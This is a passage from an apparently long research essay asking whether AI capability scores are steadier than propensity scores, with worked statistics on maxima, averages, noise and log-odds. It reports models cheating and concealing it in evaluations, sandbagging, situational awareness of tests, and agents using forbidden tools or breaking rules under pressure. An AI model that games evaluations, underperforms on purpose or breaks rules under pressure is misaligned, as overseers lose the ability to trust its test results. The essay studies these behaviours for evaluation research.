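where μ is a part that all facts share, eᵢ is the fact's own part, and α sets how much they share. If the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, each training step pushes every old fact in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The old facts stay distinct from one another, but the model now leans towards the wrong region when it answers. Once it has learned the new facts, a standard component that keeps the size of the internal signal fixed makes training undo the push, and the old answers return. Separate small changes to each fact build up over time, and those cause the lasting loss.

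Palit and colleagues restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update, which is good evidence that the facts were still stored. One accuracy figure after fine-tuning can't show whether a skill is gone or still stored but inaccessible. However, these experiments concern isolated facts, and a skill such as writing a working program may not survive in the same way.

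### Refusing, stopping early and failing on purpose

A test usually marks an attempt as a failure if the model does not give the right answer, whatever the reason. Refusal is the easiest reason to spot. Evaluators often keep refusals from affecting ability scores by testing versions of a model without its usual safeguards.

Low effort is harder to detect because it looks much like low ability. GPT-5 did worse than a smaller version of itself on simulated networks, possibly because it stopped sooner. Some newer models partly control their own effort. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 uses adaptive reasoning, in which the model chooses whether and how much to reason before each action. An evaluator who sets the token budget therefore no longer controls how much effort such a model makes within it.

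A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models do a milder version of this when instructed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that they were uneducated or had schooling up to various levels. The largest Llama and Gemma models mostly scored higher when told they had more education. Across all models, each extra level added about 0.7 points. This shows that a score can fall because the context calls for a less capable performance. But the effect is small and the models were prompted to do this, so it is not evidence that they hide their abilities unprompted.

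Deliberate failure would matter most if a model could tell a test from real use and behaved differently in the two. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness", along with reasoning about the test environment. But the misbehaviour it describes is mainly cheating and concealment, which would raise a score or hide how the model got it. METR also expects misbehaviour in tests to weaken as a warning sign over time, since future models that misbehave much less may have learned to avoid detection.

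### Three time horizons for one model

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or scope to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow, whether or not the model means to deceive. Every model in its analysis of hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI concludes that how developers train a model matters a good deal. An automatic monitor found the attempts and probably missed some. AISI's staff also read transcripts before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no published score includes a successful cheat.

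METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the number of tasks at more than 100. METR uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, here the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold, so the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

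A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model refuses, gives up or deliberately fails a task with probability r, cheats with probability h, and otherwise makes an honest attempt that succeeds with probability q. The table gives the score under three marking rules, assuming that every cheat would pass if allowed. The hypothetical model has r = 10%, h = 20% and q = 60%.

| Cheating attempts | Score | Hypothetical model | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
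|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | (1 − r − h)q | 42% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | (1 − r − h)q / (1 − h) | 52.5% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | (1 − r − h)q + h | 62% | over 270 hours | none reported |

None of the three rules recovers the hypothetical model's 60%. Leaving out the cheating attempts would recover it if the model never refused and cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. In METR's data, leaving them out removed all the results for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

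METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives 11.3 hours, which Transformer puts roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. That rule is right if the model cheated because it could not solve the task, but too harsh if it could have solved the task honestly and took a shortcut. Nobody knows which is true, because there was no honest attempt to observe. The figure of over 270 hours is far outside the range METR trusts. It may reflect skill at finding weaknesses in software, which the tasks were not meant to measure.

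METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

METR also thinks that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A different instruction could therefore change GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon without changing how well it programs.

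### What this does to the assumption

The stability claim is about the success rate s(m, t, c), which depends on both skill and willingness, so some of the variation in capability scores is variation in propensity. A defender of the claim can reply that capability means q, the success rate when the model tries, so only q has to be stable. The forum experiment gives this some support, since q seems to have changed little between bold and plain answers on easy tasks. But q did change on chess, and between reasoning and bare answers, even though the models were apparently trying.

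The formulas also show that refusals distort scores mainly on tasks the model does well. If refusals rise by 20 points at the expense of honest attempts, the score falls by 20 points times q, which is 12 points when q is 60% and one point when q is 5%. Undetected cheating has the largest effect on tasks the model does badly, because each extra point of it raises the score by 1 − q. That is almost a full point on tasks the model can hardly do, such as those in many dangerous-capability tests.

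## Is the contrast produced by comparing a maximum with an average?

Even if evaluators could remove every refusal, early stop and cheat from their scores, capabilities might still look steadier than propensities because of how evaluators summarise results. If they report the best score for capabilities and the average for propensities, the two measures will change differently across contexts, even if a model's abilities and tendencies vary by the same amount.

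### The argument in symbols

The argument takes a capability to be the highest success rate s(m, t, c) in the set C of contexts that evaluators tried:

capability = max of s(m, t, c) over all c in C

It takes a propensity to be the average rate over the contexts in which people use the model:

propensity = Σ w(c) · s(m, t, c)

Here w(c) is the share of use that happens in context c, and the shares add up to 1.

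Adding a context to C can never lower the maximum, but it can raise or lower the average. The average can also change when the shares change, even if the model behaves the same in every context. Depending on the shares, it can take any value between the lowest rate and the highest. A change in who uses a model, or for what, can therefore shift its measured propensity substantially without changing its measured capability.

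### Ten contexts

Suppose a model's rates in ten contexts are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The arithmetic is the same whether these are success rates on a hacking task or rates of lying to a customer. At first, users are spread evenly over the five contexts with the highest rates. Later they all move to the five with the lowest.

| Summary | Users in the top five contexts | Users in the bottom five | Change |
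|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the contexts in use | 0.76 | 0.30 | −0.46 |
| Maximum over the contexts in use | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Average over all ten contexts | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Maximum over all ten contexts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

If an evaluator reports the average lying score over the contexts in use but the maximum hacking score over all ten contexts, they would conclude that the tendency to lie fell sharply while the ability to hack held steady, even though both conclusions come from the same ten numbers.

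The table also shows that the capability figure stays steady in this example because the set of contexts is fixed when the users move, not because the figure is a maximum. The average over all ten contexts is just as steady, and the maximum over the contexts in use falls almost as far as the average over those contexts. The usual comparison changes both the statistic and the set of contexts, and here the change in the set accounts for most of the difference.

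The choice of statistic matters more when users move gradually, because a maximum depends on which contexts are possible, not on how common they are. If 1% of use stays in the top five contexts and 99% moves to the bottom five, the average weighted by use is about 0.305, but the maximum remains 0.90 because somebody still uses the best context.

Neither the maximum nor the average is robust to a change that affects every context. If an update to the system prompt lowered all ten rates by 0.1, both would fall by 0.1. The maximum can also be less robust than the average. If the provider withdrew the best context, for instance by removing a tool, the maximum would drop from 0.90 to 0.80, while the average would drop only from 0.53 over all ten contexts to 0.49 over the remaining nine.

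### A maximum depends on the search

An evaluator who tried only the bottom five contexts would report a capability of 0.50, although the model reaches 0.90 elsewhere. How close a reported maximum comes to the real one depends on how many contexts the evaluator tried and how well they chose them. The table shows the average result for an evaluator who picks contexts at random from the ten and measures each rate exactly.

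| Contexts tried | Average best rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

The best score an evaluator can expect rises from the average, if they try one context, to the maximum, if they try all ten. With three contexts, their best score is on average 0.13 below the maximum, and there is about a one in twelve chance that it is no higher than 0.50.

In practice, evaluators don't know how many contexts exist. When someone finds a new technique, the maximum can jump, as it did with step-by-step prompting. An average over the prompts people were using would hardly have moved at first, and would have risen only as the technique spread. A maximum therefore doesn't fall when a good context becomes less popular, but it can rise when someone discovers a better one, which is the bigger worry for safety testing.

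### Noise pushes a maximum upwards

Incomplete search makes a reported maximum too low, while chance makes it too high. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% in each of ten contexts, and an evaluator scores each context on 20 tasks. Chance will push some scores above 50% and others below. These errors tend to cancel in the average of the ten scores, which has an expected value of 50%. The highest score will usually be one that chance pushed up, and its expected value is 67%.

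For k contexts with the same true rate p, each scored on n tasks, the expected best score is roughly

p + eₖ · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the typical error of one score, here about 11 points. The factor eₖ is the expected highest of k draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for ten contexts. With ten contexts of 100 tasks each, the expected best score falls to about 58%. With 100 contexts of 20 tasks each, it rises to about 77%. An evaluator who tries more contexts without running more tasks in each will therefore report a higher capability on average, even if context makes no difference.

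The bias is larger when more contexts are nearly tied for best. In the earlier example, where the rates ran from 0.9 to 0.1, scoring each context on 20 tasks would give an expected best score of about 0.92. This is only 0.02 too high, because few other contexts could score higher than the best one by luck.

Noise also makes a maximum less repeatable than an average, contrary to the idea that maxima are naturally steady. If the evaluator repeated the whole test with ten contexts, each with a true score of 50%, the average of the ten scores would typically vary by about 3.5 points between repetitions, and the best score by about 6.5.

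An evaluator can avoid this upward bias by choosing the best context on one set of tasks and then scoring it again on new ones. In the example, the second score would average 50%, and the apparent gain of 17 points would disappear. The second score can still underestimate the true maximum, because the evaluator may have picked the wrong context. Many evaluators don't take even simpler precautions. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons.

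Evaluators can also choose between reporting the best total score from a single context and adding up the best score on each task across contexts. The second figure is always at least as high, and may be higher than any single context can reach. In Parupudi's fragility grid, gemma4-31b had an optimistic accuracy of 0.98, which counts the best result for each question, but its best single configuration scored 0.886. A user would need to know in advance which configuration suits each question to close that gap.

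### Maximum and typical performance in psychology

Personnel psychologists have dealt with a similar pair of quantities for decades. Lee Cronbach, who wrote a standard textbook on psychological testing, divided the tests that employers use into two kinds. In tests of maximum performance, such as intelligence tests, people are encouraged to get the best score they can. Tests of typical performance concern what people do from day to day, or in Cronbach's words "not what the person can do but what he does".

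In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied this distinction to supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance from the speed and accuracy of cashiers' scanning over ordinary shifts, and maximum performance from short timed sessions. According to Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a review of hiring rules, the two correlated only slightly, so a cashier's results in the timed sessions were a poor guide to their ordinary work. A later meta-analysis, which pooled the results of other studies, estimated the correlation at 0.42. At that value, people's best performance accounts for about 18% of the variation in their usual performance.

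Cascio and Aguinis think this causes trouble in hiring. Selection tests measure applicants' maximum performance, because the tests are short and applicants know they are being watched. Supervisors later rate the same people on their typical performance over months of normal work. This mismatch may partly explain why selection tests rarely account for more than a quarter of the variation in job ratings. A company has much the same problem if it picks a model by its best benchmark result and then judges it by a year of ordinary use.

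Sackett and colleagues, however, defined maximum performance by its conditions, not as the highest value in a set of scores. People perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, are told to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. Typical performance occurs under the opposite conditions. Sackett has since described maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand, which rules out luck. His example is a basketball player who makes seven of ten free throws when concentrating. If the player once makes ten in a row, the maximum is still seven out of ten. Similarly, the capability formula takes the highest rate, not the best single result.

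Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, compare typical and maximum performance without changing the statistic. They studied teamwork among 167 business students, whose classmates rated them anonymously on the same 13-item scale for both kinds of performance. Maximum performance was measured over five days of close scrutiny, and each student's score for it was the average of the ratings from four or five classmates, so only the conditions differed. Klehe and Latham criticise earlier studies whose two measurements were not comparable, including some that took the highest value achieved under typical conditions as the maximum, which is the procedure in the artifact argument.

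Their results support a real difference between ability and motivation. Tests of task-related knowledge and skill predicted both kinds of performance, while measures of motivation predicted only typical performance. The finding has limits, since only 79 of the students completed the interviews that measured motivation, and five days is a mild version of a maximum-performance condition. But it fits Sackett and colleagues' explanation that nearly everyone tries hard when they know they are being observed for a short time, so the remaining differences between people are mostly differences in ability. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson tested part of this explanation with 138 people who searched for information on the internet, and found that their effort rose significantly in the maximum-performance condition.

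Defenders of the capability-robustness assumption therefore have a better argument than the arithmetic of maximums and averages. Measures of ability could be steadier because good test conditions hold effort constant, and elicitation is partly an attempt to create such conditions for a model. The analogy is incomplete, though, because job applicants want a high score, while a model may decline a hacking exercise or stop early because the exercise tests hacking. Even with people, the evidence is mixed on whether maximum-performance conditions raise performance. Klehe and Latham count two laboratory experiments in which they did and one in which they did not.

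Sackett concluded in 2007 that few studies had made the comparison properly. He wrote that a fair comparison needs two reliable measures of the same kind, taken at the same time and at the same level of detail. Most comparisons of AI capability and propensity would fail this standard, including the comparison of *PropensityBench* scores with LMArena ratings.

### What evaluators actually report

The artifact argument holds only if evaluators report maxima for capabilities and averages for propensities. Voudouris and colleagues describe the opposite as standard practice, with capabilities measured by average benchmark performance and propensities by worst-case behavior in red-teaming. Practice varies, and each description is accurate for some evaluations.

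| Type of test | Measures | Summary over contexts | Effect of adding contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | Capability | One fixed context | None, because nobody adds any |
| Dangerous-capability test | Capability | Best result found | Can only rise |
| Red-teaming | Propensity | Worst behaviour found | Can only rise |
| Behavioural benchmark | Propensity | Average over situations | Can rise or fall |

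The argument draws on dangerous-capability tests and behavioural benchmarks. Dangerous-capability testers do look for the best result, as in Project Zero's best-of-20 scores. But even these tests fit the argument only loosely, because many developers try a few scaffolds and then report a success rate in the one they prefer.

Standard benchmarks do not fit the contrast between a maximum and an average over contexts, because they average over questions and usually keep the context fixed. Their scores can look steady simply because no one has varied the context. When researchers have varied it without keeping only the best result, ability scores have often moved a lot, as in the tests of punctuation and spacing by Sclar and colleagues. The artifact argument would predict this, since abilities should look about as context-dependent as anything else when no maximum is taken.

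Red-teaming does the reverse, because it measures a propensity by its worst case. Once testers have found a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice, further prompts can make the result worse but not better. In the example of ten contexts, an evaluator who averaged hacking scores over the contexts in use and reported the worst case for lying would reverse the result. Hacking ability would fall from 0.76 to 0.30, and the tendency to lie would stay at 0.90.

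In *PropensityBench*, o3's rates were 2.2% without pressure, 10.5% with it, and 40.3% with both pressure and the harmless-sounding tool name. If these three conditions were equally common in use, the average would be 17.7%. If 90% of use involved no pressure and the other two conditions split the rest, the average would be 4.5%. The worst case is 40.3% either way, so a tendency reported as a maximum is as steady as any capability.

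Worst-case reporting has the same upward bias. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time whatever the prompt, and red-teamers try 100 prompts ten times each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one prompt will produce misbehaviour in two or more of its ten attempts. The red-teamers could then report a prompt that works at least 20% of the time, even though the choice of prompt has no effect. Rerunning the successful prompts would expose the error, just as testing on new tasks does for a capability score.

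Voudouris and colleagues also object that worst-case results come from a tiny part of the space of possible contexts, chosen because it was likely to produce bad behaviour. Testers then can't separate what a model does only under contrived provocation from what it would reliably do across the situations that matter. They ask how to reconcile a low score on a test of social skill with a red team's success in getting the same model to scheme in an artificial scenario. The two findings may not conflict, because the same model can have, for example, an average of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9.

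### When a maximum is the right quantity

A defender of the assumption can accept this arithmetic and still argue that a maximum is the correct measure of a dangerous capability. An attacker trying to break into a company's network chooses the prompt, the scaffold and the budget, tries again after a failure, and can see when an attack has worked. If one context in ten gives a 90% success rate, the attacker will use that context, and the other nine are irrelevant. A developer who reported the average of 0.53 would understate the risk.

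For unintended harm, the average matters more than the maximum. If a model deletes files without permission in 0.1% of sessions, a million sessions produce about 1,000 incidents, and the rate in an unusual context matters only to the extent that people use the model in that context. Rare behaviour can still matter a great deal, because something that happens on average once in a million sessions has a 63% chance of happening at least once in that many. But the relevant figure is still a rate over real use. On this view, evaluators can reasonably report a maximum for capabilities and an average for propensities, because they are answering different questions.

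This is a good reason to report maxima for misuse, but it doesn't support the stability claim. Misuse risk depends on the maximum over the contexts an attacker can reach, while evaluators measure the maximum over the contexts they tried. The two match only if the testers have at least as much skill, time and access to published techniques as the attackers they stand in for. Project Zero's later scores showed that Meta's tests of GPT-4 Turbo fell well short of this.

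Attackers also differ in the rate they can reach. One who tries three of the ten contexts at random will average 0.77 if they can tell which worked best, and 0.53 if they can't. Many of the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues may have been closer to the second case. Sackett similarly argued that people's typical and maximum performance are ends of a continuum and that any comparison between them is relative. An evaluator could report the expected result for a novice, a skilled individual and a well-funded team instead of a single maximum.

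The defence also depends on who chooses the context, which is a separate question from whether a capability or a propensity is being measured. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page to make someone's AI agent leak data is choosing the context to exploit a propensity, so the worst case is the right figure. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes is relying on a capability, but its staff will write their requests in whatever way comes naturally, so the maximum is of little use to it. It needs the average over those requests, or perhaps the minimum.

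### How much of the contrast the argument explains

In the example of ten contexts, identical rates produce a steady maximum and a shifting average, so that pattern is no evidence that abilities and tendencies differ. Someone who defends the assumption by citing capability results that held up when the users changed, and propensity results that did not, has to show that both used the same statistic and the same set of contexts.

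The argument explains why capabilities stay steady much better than it explains why propensities change. When Sehwag and colleagues renamed the forbidden tool, they changed only that feature and kept the same counting rule, yet o3 used the tool more. A shift in the mix of contexts cannot explain the increase, so o3's tendency to use the tool does depend on context.

Comparing a maximum with an average also cannot explain the fine-tuning results of Domingues and colleagues, who averaged both quantities. Experiments that use the same statistic for both, with a single model in different contexts, are a more direct check.

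The usual comparison can also reach the right answer by a bad method. Suppose a model's success rate varied little, between 0.8 and 0.9 in all ten contexts, while its rate of lying ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The maximum for ability would stay at 0.9, and the average for lying would change as users moved between contexts. If ability also ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the maximum and the average would behave in exactly the same way. An evaluator would see a difference only by also calculating the average for ability, which could move by at most 0.1 in the first case and by as much as 0.8 in the second.

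## What happens when both are measured in the same way?

To find out whether a model's abilities are steadier than its tendencies, a researcher would have to test both under the same conditions. A fair comparison needs four things:

- The same model, with the same weights, takes both kinds of test.
- Both tests go through the same changes of context, such as the same rewordings, scaffolds or threats.
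- The researcher summarises both in the same way, for example as an average over the same contexts.
- The scale allows for floors and ceilings, because a score near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

No published study appears to meet all four conditions. Several meet two or three, and together they give a rough idea of what a proper comparison might find.

### Percentage points near 0% and 100%

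Statisticians often deal with floors and ceilings by converting a rate p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate from 50% to 73%, but from 2% to about 5% and from 98% to about 99%. A change of context that shifts log-odds by the same amount therefore looks large near 50% and tiny near 0% or 100%. The table converts to log-odds two changes in a tendency and two in an ability.

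| Change | Before | After | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 uses the forbidden tool: pressure added | 2.2% | 10.5% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| o3 uses the forbidden tool: pressure and a harmless name added | 2.2% | 40.3% | 38.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA Level 2: better scaffold | 56% | 84% | 28 | 1.4 |
| text-davinci-002 on word problems: step-by-step prompt | 17.7% | 78.7% | 61.0 | 2.8 |

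The step-by-step prompt had the largest effect in percentage points, but combining pressure with a harmless name had the largest effect in log-odds. Starace's figure for Opus leaves out runs that ended in a software fault. Counting those runs as failures gives 70% and a change of only 0.6.

Log-odds are sensitive to small changes in counts when rates are near 0%. In the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, 2.2% is only about 22 of 979 scenarios. If o3 had used the tool in ten fewer, the larger change in log-odds would be 4.0 instead of 3.4. A rate of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so researchers usually add half a success and half a failure to the counts.

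A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test also scores 25% on average. The formula (p − 0.25) / 0.75 corrects an accuracy of p for guessing. With this correction, a fall from 40% to 30% becomes a fall from 20% to 7%, and the drop in log-odds grows from 0.4 to about 1.3.

Percentage points are still better than log-odds for predicting harm. If a model goes from breaking a rule in 2% of sessions to 10%, a company running a million sessions has 80,000 more incidents.

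### The same change of format

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) came close to a matched comparison. In one part, five models answered 220 questions, once by choosing from listed options and once in their own words. Most of the questions tested for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses), social bias, or common misconceptions, all of which Gringras classes as safety. Fifty came from MMLU, and ten were factual questions about how AI models work.

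| Test | Options listed | Own words | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 | +0.8 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 | +2.0 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 | −0.6 |
| Facts about AI models | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 | −0.1 |

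In percentage points, sycophancy moved about twice as much as MMLU, which fits the assumption that propensities are less robust, but the other two safety tests, BBQ and TruthfulQA, moved less than MMLU. In log-odds, TruthfulQA still moved less than MMLU, while BBQ moved most. The BBQ figure depends on a handful of answers, because models answering in their own words gave only about five unsafe answers out of 600. The evidence is mixed, and the two ability tests used only 60 questions.

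Gringras also scored answers differently depending on the format, using a program to read the multiple-choice answers and a language model to judge the rest. Some of the MMLU questions made little sense without their options, and excluding three of them reduced the gap in the simplest condition from 8.8 points to 6.0.

A judge's instructions can affect how the same answers are scored. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared twelve wordings of the judge's prompt on saved answers from six models. The rankings mostly agreed, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. The safest and least safe models kept their places, but some in the middle swapped. A matched comparison would have to score capability and propensity tests with the same method.

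### The same scaffolds

The main part of the study by Gringras compared six models on four safety benchmarks, without a scaffold and with each of three scaffolds. It collected 62,808 answers and kept 60,112 after exclusions. The average share of safe answers was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer. It fell to 68.6% with map-reduce, a scaffold that splits a question into parts, answers them in separate calls to the model, and combines the results.

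Other researchers have cited the study as evidence that scaffolds barely affect safety scores once the answer format is held constant. The averages broadly support this. The map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question, so it also changed the format. When Gringras put the options back on 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

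Averaging across models also hides large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce barely changed the average score, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

BBQ shows how a change in tendency can look like a change in ability. In some of its questions, the passage leaves the answer open, and the unbiased reply is that nobody can tell. In others, the passage gives the answer. The critic scaffold raised the share of correct replies from 96.8% to 98.6% on the open questions, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the others. The critic was instructed to look for biased replies, so it probably made the models more likely to say they couldn't tell on both kinds of question. Finding an answer in a passage is an ability, so the extra caution looked like a 17-point loss of reading skill. In log-odds, the gain of 0.8 and the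 loss of 1.0 are nearly the same size.

Scaffolds have moved ability scores much more than these safety averages, by up to 28 points in Starace's comparison. The capability-robustness assumption predicts the opposite, but the tasks also differ. GAIA questions need web searches and files, while a model can answer most of Gringras's questions in a single reply. His ReAct scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 runs, so the scaffold did almost nothing in the rest.

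Gringras also tested ability in the same scaffolds, using 500 two-option questions about AI models as a control. No scaffold significantly lowered any model's score, which suggests that ability is steady, though this depends on how TruthfulQA is classified. Map-reduce cut TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points, and Parupudi classified TruthfulQA as a test of what models know. If it is an ability test, map-reduce reduced an ability without changing average sycophancy. Researchers would have to decide what each test measures before they see the results.

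### The same pressure

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) measured rule-keeping and task success in the same agents under low and high pressure. They adapted three agent benchmarks, covering travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and added a medical scenario. One task required the agent to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, even though every train would arrive too late.

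| Model | Rules kept, low to high pressure | Goals reached, low to high pressure | Rules, change in log-odds | Goals, change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% to 32.2% | 13.1% to 9.2% | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% to 32.8% | 12.2% to 11.6% | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% to 39.7% | 48.1% to 50.0% | −0.14 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% to 46.8% | 66.3% to 58.5% | −0.94 | −0.33 |
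| GPT-4o | 71.1% to 54.5% | 60.9% to 69.0% | −0.72 | +0.36 |

Rule-keeping changed more than success in all five models, in both percentage points and log-odds. This is the closest any existing result comes to directly supporting the claim that capabilities are more robust than propensities. However, when a score starts near zero, a fall in percentage points can look misleadingly small. Qwen3-8B's success fell by 3.9 points and its rule-keeping by 10.4, but the two falls are almost equal in log-odds.

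However, success here doesn't cleanly measure ability, because agents that broke rules to reach their goals still counted as successful. GPT-4o probably succeeded more often under pressure because it broke rules, which could also have hidden a loss of skill. The rule-keeping figures don't cleanly measure propensity either. Jiang and Tang think Qwen3-8B mostly lost track of the rules during long runs, which is a failure of ability.

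Threats have little effect on ordinary knowledge tests. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) added one of eight messages to difficult exam questions, including a promised tip of a trillion dollars and a threat to kick a puppy. They ran five models 25 times on each of 298 questions. Average scores usually changed little. The largest improvement came from a story about a mother with cancer, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on engineering questions by almost 10 points. An invented email threatening to shut the model down lowered the scores of two Gemini models because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

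Scores on single questions moved by as much as 36 points, but some of these changes may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of 25 attempts will typically differ by about 14 points. Among hundreds of questions, a few would differ by 30 or 40 points.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is also the model whose use of the forbidden tool rose from 3.7% to 77.8% in Sehwag and colleagues' tests. This rise contrasts sharply with its exam scores, but the pressure was much weaker in the exam. Meincke and colleagues added a single message, while Sehwag and colleagues sent up to twelve.

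The forum post *prompt framing changes llm performance and safety* put the same nine short framings, such as a plea of urgency or an instruction to take a deep breath, before the questions in three ability tests and before 440 harmful requests. It tested a small and a large model from each of three families. Within a family, the median ability score changed by between −5% and +18% of its original value, and compliance with harmful requests by between −41% and +41%.

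This only weakly supports the comparative claim, because relative changes make small shifts in a low rate look large. A model whose compliance with harmful requests falls from 10% to 7% has changed by 30% in relative terms, but by only three percentage points. The harmful requests were also the noisiest test, with a typical error of 18%, compared with 3% to 9% for the ability tests. All nine framings lowered compliance in the OpenAI models by 28% to 41%, which suggests that the content of the framings hardly mattered to those models.

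### Weak changes and strong ones

Researchers who compare a propensity under threat with a capability under a change of punctuation will find that the propensity changes more. They will learn little from this about which is more robust, because pressure gives a model a reason to behave differently and a new separator between examples does not.

Some prompt changes directly address the behaviour being measured. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether six models made safe tool calls under a neutral system prompt, one that stressed safety, and one that encouraged tool use. The share of safe calls varied across the prompts by 21 points for Claude (74% to 95%) and 57 points for GPT-5.2 (16% to 73%). These ranges are much closer in log-odds, at 1.9 for Claude and 2.7 for GPT-5.2, partly because Claude was near the ceiling. The equivalent test for a capability would add a useful hint to the prompt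 or tell the model not to check its work.

A harmless rewording of a behavioural test is the fair counterpart to a new separator. Participants in a training programme tested such rewordings in a five-day project and posted the results on an online forum in 2026. They rewrote prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy in 26 ways, from typos and formatting to changes of tone, and tried them on 14 models. They expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be more consistent, but neither pattern was clear in the data.

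The only consistent result was that models became more sycophantic when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical. This effect was smaller in more capable models, but that trend depended largely on a few weak Llama models. Presenting a situation as hypothetical also arguably changes its meaning, because it removes the consequences.

The experiment was too small to show that harmless rewording doesn't affect tendencies. It used only seven original prompts, and each model answered each variation four times. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, a rate based on four answers has a typical error of 25 percentage points. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change. In the sycophancy test, almost all models varied more between rewordings than between repeats of the same prompt, so wording probably had some effect. The project didn't test abilities, so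 it can't show whether ability scores or tendency scores change more.

### Questionnaires and agents

Many tests of tendencies describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are a poor guide to what the same model would do as an agent. In their example, a model's developer plans to replace it tomorrow. A questionnaire states this and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to notice the plan in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would not be offered copying as an option.

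An agent's situation differs from a questionnaire in what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond, and how the scaffold organises its reasoning. A questionnaire is informative about an agent's behaviour only if the model's tendency persists across all four differences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think this is unlikely, but they call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

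Even two written tests can disagree. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) compared how 25 models described themselves with the advice they gave in realistic scenarios. The models often rated themselves low on impulsiveness but tended to recommend impulsive choices. *Mind the GAP* found that models that gave safe answers in text did not reliably make safe tool calls.

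Ability tests have the same weakness. Models beat experts on written virology questions in 2025, but novices who used such models in a laboratory did little better than novices who didn't. If researchers measure a tendency with a questionnaire and an ability with an agent task, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the property they measured or the type of test they used.

### An experiment that could settle it

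A decisive experiment would test ability and choice with the same small jobs, each of which the model must finish using one of ten tools. In the ability version, only one tool works, and the model must identify it from the documentation. In the choice version, all ten work, but the instructions forbid the fastest. A program records whether the model picks the working tool in the ability version or the forbidden tool in the choice version, so the scoring is the same and a random pick gives 10% in both. Refusals are counted separately. The choice version also asks the model about the rules to check that it understood them.

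A pilot would keep only tasks on which models pick that tool 20% to 80% of the time, to avoid floor and ceiling effects. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* could supply some of the choice tasks, since it includes ready-made items and scoring rubrics.

Both versions would then go through the same 60 contexts:

- Twenty harmless changes, such as new separators and rewordings.
- Twenty kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, threats and rewards.
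- Twenty kinds of help, such as solved examples, better scaffolds and larger token budgets.

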